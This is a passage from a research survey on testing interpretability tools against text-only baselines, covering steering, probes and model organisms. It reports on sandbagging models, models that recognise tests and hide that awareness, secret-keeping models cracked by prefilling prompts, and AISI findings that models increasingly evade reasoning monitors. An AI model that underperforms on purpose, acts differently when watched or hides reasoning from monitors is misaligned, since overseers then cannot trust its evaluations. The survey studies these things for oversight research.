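In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods for a wider range of side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. Any activation method that included the concept more often than their main prompt baseline also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 concepts. The first three columns are changes from the unsteered model on the judge's scale of 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall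 improvement that remained when the instructions were in other languages.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
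| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Even a fixed template with the concept filled in beat difference-in-means by a wide margin, so the prompt's success does not depend on careful writing. A-PSR and FLAS increased the concept's presence more than either prompt did, but they also reduced relevance much more. The overall comparison weights eleven side effects equally, so a user who cared about only one of them might prefer a different method. Yang and colleagues also point out that steering, unlike a prompt, has an adjustable strength.

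The ranking also depends on the minimum text quality the benchmark requires. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculated AxBench scores using only concepts for which every method reached a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. Raising the minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 shrank a gap between methods, measured in improvement over the unsteered model, from 186 to 46 percentage points. At 1.7, no concept qualified. The choice of concepts also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking narrow concepts from SAE features, and for sampling its instructions instead of designing them to test each concept.

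### Removing gender bias by deleting words

A similar problem arose with SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 for removing unwanted information from a classifier. SHIFT identifies the SAE features with the largest effect on the classifier, and a person inspects them and switches off those unrelated to the task. The test used short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, so a classifier could learn to detect gender instead of profession. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated.

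*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" before training the classifier. The worst-group column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across combinations of gender and profession.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – |
| SHIFT, 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 76% |
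| Only the 10 features at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 later features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on data without the bias | 93% | – |

SHIFT used layer 4, where it did slightly better than deleting words, and it reached 93% after further training on the biased data. Deleting words did best at layer 1. The two methods therefore perform about equally well, but deleting words needs neither an SAE nor a full language model. A classifier trained only on another model's token embeddings, with the gendered words removed, reached 92.7%.

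Ten of the features are at the embedding layer, where switching off a gender feature is almost the same as deleting the word. These ten account for most of SHIFT's improvement in the worst group, so SHIFT may succeed largely by doing the same thing as the simple method. The later features raised overall accuracy by about as much, which is weak evidence that SHIFT could also remove something more abstract.

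Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and said the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he maintained that SHIFT's main attraction was that it could remove a known bias without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Deleting words doesn't need such examples either, but it does need a list of the words that carry the unwanted information. That list is short for gender in biographies, but no comparable list exists for the difference between a correct answer and one that merely pleases the user. The post recommends testing SHIFT on problems of that kind.

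### Tasks on which a prompt is weaker

A prompt should compete less well with steering when other text in the conversation contradicts it. In their work on RePS, Wu and colleagues tested whether models could keep avoiding a behaviour, such as including a telephone number, when the user told them to ignore the instruction against it. One version of each model relied on a written instruction, and another on a steering vector with its direction reversed.

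Without opposition, prompting kept concepts out of the answers better than the vector did for all four Gemma models. With opposition, the vector did clearly better on the two largest models, but the result on the smaller ones depended on the layer. The written instruction also became less reliable as the models grew, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to disregard earlier ones. When the opposition instead consisted of many examples of the unwanted behaviour, the vector did about as well as a written instruction placed after the user's message, and better than one placed before it.

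The vector has an advantage here because it isn't part of the conversation, so the user can't override it with words. But the test still scores outputs, using simple programs to check for the forbidden behaviour and a judge to rate relevance and fluency. Another text-only method could also do well, such as a program that rejects any answer containing a telephone number and requests a new answer, whatever the user wrote. The result shows that steering can be a more robust control than a prompt, but not that the vector captures how the model represents telephone numbers.

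Steering can also add to a prompt instead of replacing it. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as writing a certain number of sections. With the prompt alone, Gemma 2 2B followed 66.8% of them. A single-layer version of their method raised this to 83.2%, while the judge's coherence rating fell from 88.6 to 84.5. As in conditional probing, the comparison measures what the intervention adds to the text, but it doesn't rule out that a second, more emphatic prompt would have helped as much.

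Another promising task is getting a model that can recognise tests to behave during them as it would in real use. A prompt is poorly suited to this, because the model may disregard a statement that it is not being tested, or even treat the statement as evidence of a test. Intervening on the model's activations could in principle change whether it classifies its situation as a test, without adding any text for it to disregard.

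Researchers would still judge success on this task by outputs, comparing the steered model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. They would need to know its real-use behaviour in advance, which is possible with a model organism they have trained to behave in a particular way in each setting. Even then, a vector might suppress one test-time habit without affecting the model's recognition of the test. If a model adds extra comments to its code whenever it recognises a test, for example, a vector that makes it write fewer comments would pass, although the vector has nothing to do with tests. Researchers could check for this by training in a second, unrelated habit that also appears only during tests, and choosing the vector without reference to either habit. If steering removed both habits in tests and changed neither behaviour in ordinary use, it would be more plausible that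 the vector had changed the model's assessment of whether it was being tested.

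## Building tasks that require the hidden state

Another way to test a detector is to run it on a model organism that never writes about what it is doing, so that the detector can't succeed by finding an admission in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, measures how much probes depend on such admissions.

### Models that keep the behaviour out of the text

The paper covers three behaviours: bias, sycophancy and sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. In many test sets, the text reveals the behaviour, for example in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out the tokens with this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard practice when researchers test monitors that read a model's output.

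The researchers also trained model organisms whose outputs never mention the behaviour, and compared the probes' AUROC on these models with that on unfiltered data.

| Behaviour | Unfiltered data | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

For sandbagging, the probes score close to chance on the model organism, apparently because they had learned to detect evidence in the text and could detect little without it.

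But the two columns also differ in how the behaviour arises. A model that sandbags because its system prompt tells it to has to represent that instruction in some form. A model that has learned from examples to give wrong answers may have become worse at the task and have no intention to underperform that a probe could find. The low scores show that probes validated on revealing text can fail when that text is absent, but not whether a better probe could have succeeded.

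Sandbagging organisms may behave the same way in every conversation, but evaluation awareness varies from prompt to prompt. To test a detector of evaluation awareness, researchers therefore need a label for each prompt that records whether the model recognised it as a test. Asking the model afterwards is a separate interaction, and its written reasoning may not mention what it recognised. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to provide this label itself.

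Donnelly and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 machine-written documents about a fictional company, Guild AI. In these documents, the company's X100 models add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The model then used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test, so they had another model edit that reasoning to remove mentions of tests or the sign. They trained the model on 5,000 edited responses, and then on 31,644 pairs that rewarded the edited reasoning and the correct use of the sign.

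When told that it was an X100, the finished model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of its answers to real user prompts from the WildChat collection. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the rate was only 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. The model had clearly learned the rule, but without being told whether it was under evaluation, it mostly recognised just the look of an exam question. The sign was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where the original had suspected that the user was testing it (−0.09).

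Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later. They built them all on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method, measured just before the model starts to reason, with 95% intervals.

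| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.56 (0.53–0.60) |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.72 (0.69–0.74) |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 0.66 (0.62–0.70) | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |
| Triggers | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) | 0.52 (0.45–0.58) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

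EvalAwareBench and Triggers consist of prompts that deliberately hint at a test. None of the three methods did well on all four sets, and all were near chance on Triggers. These scores are somewhat inflated because each column is the best of 10 to 22 versions. When Donnelly and colleagues switched off the oracle's special training and again picked the best of its 18 versions, the median was still 0.58, so the training added little.

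The first word of the prompt is a simpler explanation for the BBH scores. It is always "Answer" or "Make", and it predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. The label isn't strictly hidden on the other sets either. The organism is a single fixed model, and its use of the sign barely changes when it answers the same prompt again, so the prompt nearly determines the label. A text classifier trained on enough of the organism's answers could learn which prompts trigger the sign, and would be a useful baseline for the WildChat scores.

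One of the ten probes used a direction computed from prompts that state outright whether the model is in a test. As a detector, it was no better than chance on three of the four sets. But adding the same direction to the activations increased how often the sign appeared on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. AxBench often found the reverse, with good detectors steering badly. The direction may still be related to the model's assessment of whether it is in a test, even though it failed as a detector.

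### Models that guard a secret word

A simpler model organism plays Taboo, giving hints about a word it must never say. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the first of these models in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, and recovered the word with and without interpretability tools. In their later study of secret knowledge, Cywiński and colleagues made the comparison more demanding. They trained copies of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations each, in which the model hints at "gold", "moon" or "flag" and the word never appears. A small language model, the auditor, then read a single exchange and made one guess at the word.

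When the user had asked for a hint, the auditor could sometimes guess the secret from the text alone, since hints are meant to allow this. Its success rate rose when it also saw words or SAE features extracted from the model's activations. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which hadn't been trained to keep the secret, and this didn't help. The useful information therefore came from the secret-keeping model, not from the tools or the prompt.

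When the user demanded the word outright, the model usually refused, and a refusal contains no clue to the word. Activations ought to matter most in this case, but the tools were largely ineffective here too. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, so on many runs the activations may not have represented it.

Text-only questioning did better on their other two organisms, which conceal the user's gender and follow an encoded instruction, respectively. The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time, better than any tool that reads activations. Prefilling was much weaker on the secret word. One opening, "Here's the word and nothing else. My secret word is:", never succeeded in validation. But the training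 had mainly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language notably improved the success rate. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model could probably uncover the secrets through a longer conversation.

Whether auditing the encoded-instruction model requires its hidden state depends on the choice of text reader. The model's instruction is in the prompt, written in Base64, a standard text encoding that many language models can decode. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that couldn't decode it, because otherwise the task would have been trivial. The activations helped this auditor, but one that could decode Base64 would have needed only the prompt.

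In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking with AI agents that investigate models for hidden behaviours such as flattery. The best tools worked through conversation alone. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then learned to deny it, but made little difference on models trained in another way.

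### Traces left by fine-tuning

An early draft of the secret-knowledge study reported much better results for tools that read activations than the final version did. The secret-word models in that draft were trained only on the game, which biased their activations towards the secret whatever they were doing. Cywiński and colleagues call the tools' success on those models unrealistic. For the final version, they mixed unrelated chat into the training data to prevent this bias.

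Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this effect in 33 organisms, including six trained to keep a word secret. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, translating the average difference into words revealed the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

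An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Activations therefore gave a large advantage over text alone, but the agent was reading a by-product of repetitive training data, which might be absent from a model that acquired the same trait during ordinary training. Mixing in unrelated data removed most of this by-product, but sometimes also prevented the model from fully learning the trait.

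### A procedure for building the task

The label should vary while the text stays fixed. The most direct way to do this, as in the coin-toss example, is to run every conversation through differently fine-tuned copies of a model, so that each conversation appears equally often under each label. Researchers should generate the conversations with the original model. If one of the copies generated them, the other copies would be processing replies they would not have produced, and a probe might detect this mismatch.

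Li and colleagues tested three versions of their invented biographies. In the first, each person's attributes suited their name. They shuffled the attributes in the second and used invented names and attributes in the third. The table compares how accurately LIT, which inserts the activations into a second model, and the same model reading only the text named the person's country.

| Biographies | Text only | LIT |
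|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes invented | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version, LIT scored twice as high as the text reader, but it was guessing the country from the name rather than reading the target's knowledge. After the shuffle, its score fell to almost nothing. Li and colleagues think LIT beat the text reader because it had learned in training to answer briefly, while the text reader often ran past the 20-token limit. A lead over a text-only baseline can come from a difference as minor as answer length.

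Many labels of practical interest, such as whether a user means harm, can't vary while the text stays fixed. A benchmark for these labels should at least match the classes in vocabulary, length, format and authorship, for example by using contrastive pairs or by putting examples of every label in every format. Such a task can test only whether a probe responds to meaning.

Whichever kind of label they use, researchers should run the text-only baselines before any interpretability method. A word-count classifier will find crude leaks. The text reader should be a strong model that gets the same labelled examples as the probe and all the text the tested model processed, including its system prompt and reasoning. Researchers also need to decide whether the reader may question the tested model.

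Tools trained on activations should also be compared with a retrieval baseline. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave an AI agent a database of 26 million activations from ordinary documents, each stored with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, the agent looks up similar ones and reads the passages they came from. It did better than SAEs and an activation oracle on several tasks, including recovering secrets. On AxBench's hard negatives, it beat the oracle by 0.10 AUROC. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that tools trained on activations do not yet extract insights beyond their training data, and call for benchmarks that require such insights.

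The next check is whether the secret is present in the recorded activations. Testing the model's behaviour shows that it has learned the secret, but not that the secret is active in the recorded exchange. Researchers can test this by transplanting the stored activations into the original model and checking whether its later answers change. Injecting a vector, as Oldfield and colleagues did, instead tests whether the detector works at all.

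If the text still predicts the label on some examples, researchers should also report results on the examples where the text reader fails. It is better to select examples where the reader is uncertain than examples it gets wrong, because the text in the second group misleads any method that relies on it even partly.

The final test should use conversations from another source and models trained with another recipe, since AuditBench's results varied with the recipe. Researchers should report the headroom over the best text-only baseline and an interval for every score. The interval has to reflect how many separate models were tested, because a thousand conversations with one model contain only one independent example of its secret.

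### A worked example with invented numbers

The names and numbers in this example are invented. Researchers want to know whether a probe can detect which of two fictional suppliers, Arvello or Brontex, a purchasing assistant secretly favours. They fine-tune one copy of a model on documents that praise Arvello and another on documents that praise Brontex. Each copy answers 500 requests for office supplies. The researchers delete any mention of either supplier from the 1,000 conversations, then train the probe on 600 and test it on the other 400.

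The probe gets an AUROC of 0.99. A word-count classifier gets 0.83, because the Arvello documents stressed fast delivery and the copy trained on them often asks about deadlines. A text reader trained on the same conversations gets 0.91, so the probe improves on it by 0.08 out of a possible 0.09. The probe still scores 0.98 on the 60 test conversations where the text reader's predictions are uncertain. At this point the researchers might conclude that the probe has found the hidden preference.

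They then fine-tune a third copy, which also favours Arvello but learns from different documents. A new probe separates the two Arvello copies with an AUROC of 0.98, although they have the same preferences. Probes can evidently tell any two copies apart, and when each label has only one copy, any difference between the copies predicts the label. The first version therefore fails the audit, even though the probe beat a strong text reader and did well on the hard examples.

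The repaired version uses 60 trained copies of the model, 30 for each supplier. The training documents for the two groups are identical except for the supplier's name, and are mixed with ten times as much unrelated chat. The original model writes 200 new exchanges in which a user asks for an order with the assistant's preferred supplier and the assistant replies only that it has placed the order. Every copy then processes all 200 exchanges. The probe is trained on 30 copies and half of the exchanges, then tested on the other 30 copies and the other half of the exchanges.

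| Invented result | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Text reader | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Headroom | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Probe | 0.99 | 0.74 (0.63–0.84) |
| Activation oracle | – | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| Probe on unrelated web text | – | 0.56 (0.45–0.67) |
| Probe on new exchanges and a new training recipe | – | 0.66 (0.53–0.78) |

The text baselines score exactly 0.50 because each exchange appears equally often under both labels. The probe scores much lower than before, but this score is better evidence because the probe has never seen these copies or exchanges. The low score on unrelated web text suggests the probe mainly detects something active during the order rather than a constant trace of the fine-tuning, although the two intervals overlap slightly.

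The intervals come from resampling whole copies. Treating the repaired test's 3,000 combinations of copy and exchange as independent would give the probe an interval of about 0.72 to 0.76, which is far too narrow.

To check that the preference is present, the researchers store each copy's activations on an exchange and give them to the original model in place of its own. They ask the original model which supplier has the order, varying which name comes first. Without the transplant, it picks each supplier half the time because it has no information about either. With the transplant, it names the copy's preferred supplier 68% of the time, so the stored activations must contain the preference. The activation oracle, which scored 0.55, therefore failed to read information that was available.

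A text-only auditor who may talk to the copies has a much easier task. When someone asks a copy to choose a supplier by name, it picks its favourite 94% of the time. If the answers are independent, the majority of three answers identifies the favourite 99% of the time. The repaired benchmark supports the claim that a probe can read a preference from activations when the text reveals nothing, but it gives an auditor who can question the copies no reason to use the probe. To provide such a reason, the researchers would have to train the copies to hide the preference under questioning as well, and check that they still act on it.

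### Planted and natural secrets

The most serious objection to such benchmarks is that a planted secret may differ from one that a model acquires by itself. Cywiński and colleagues planted their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and they expect that secrets from a long process with several kinds of training may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to find. Consistent with this objection, Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had helped on models with planted secrets did not help to explain natural behaviour.

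If planted secrets are easier to read than natural ones, a method that fails on them will probably fail on natural ones too, but a method that succeeds may still fail on natural ones. Donnelly and colleagues reason this way when they call their organism an easy case, because it relies on conspicuous cues and its label eventually appears in the answer. But a planted behaviour can be harder to read than a natural one. Their organism may have learned to add the sign to anything that looks like an exam, without anything like the recognition that occurs when a model works out for itself that it is being tested. Detectors built on the original model would then fail on the organism even if they worked on natural cases.

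Some tasks use differences between models that arise from ordinary training instead of planted ones. Li and colleagues suggest using models whose training data end at different dates, so that one knows about events that the other can't. They also suggest collecting questions that two models answer differently and checking whether the second model changes its answer when it receives the first one's activations. Researchers have less control over what else differs between these models than they do when they plant the difference.

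A detector may also fail because the information is absent, as may have happened with the sandbagging and secret-word models. Information can also be in the model but hard to read from a given activation. In a larger set of invented biographies, where each attribute had at most ten possible values, a linear probe on the target's activations predicted the right value only 18% to 38% of the time. A successful transplant, as in the worked example, shows that the information is present, but an unsuccessful one is inconclusive because the original model may be unable to use another model's activations.

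These difficulties matter more as the visible text becomes less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

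Models may also mention less of what they notice. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier AISI test of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for version 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. To a monitor that reads only the reasoning, the newer model would have seemed less aware of tests.
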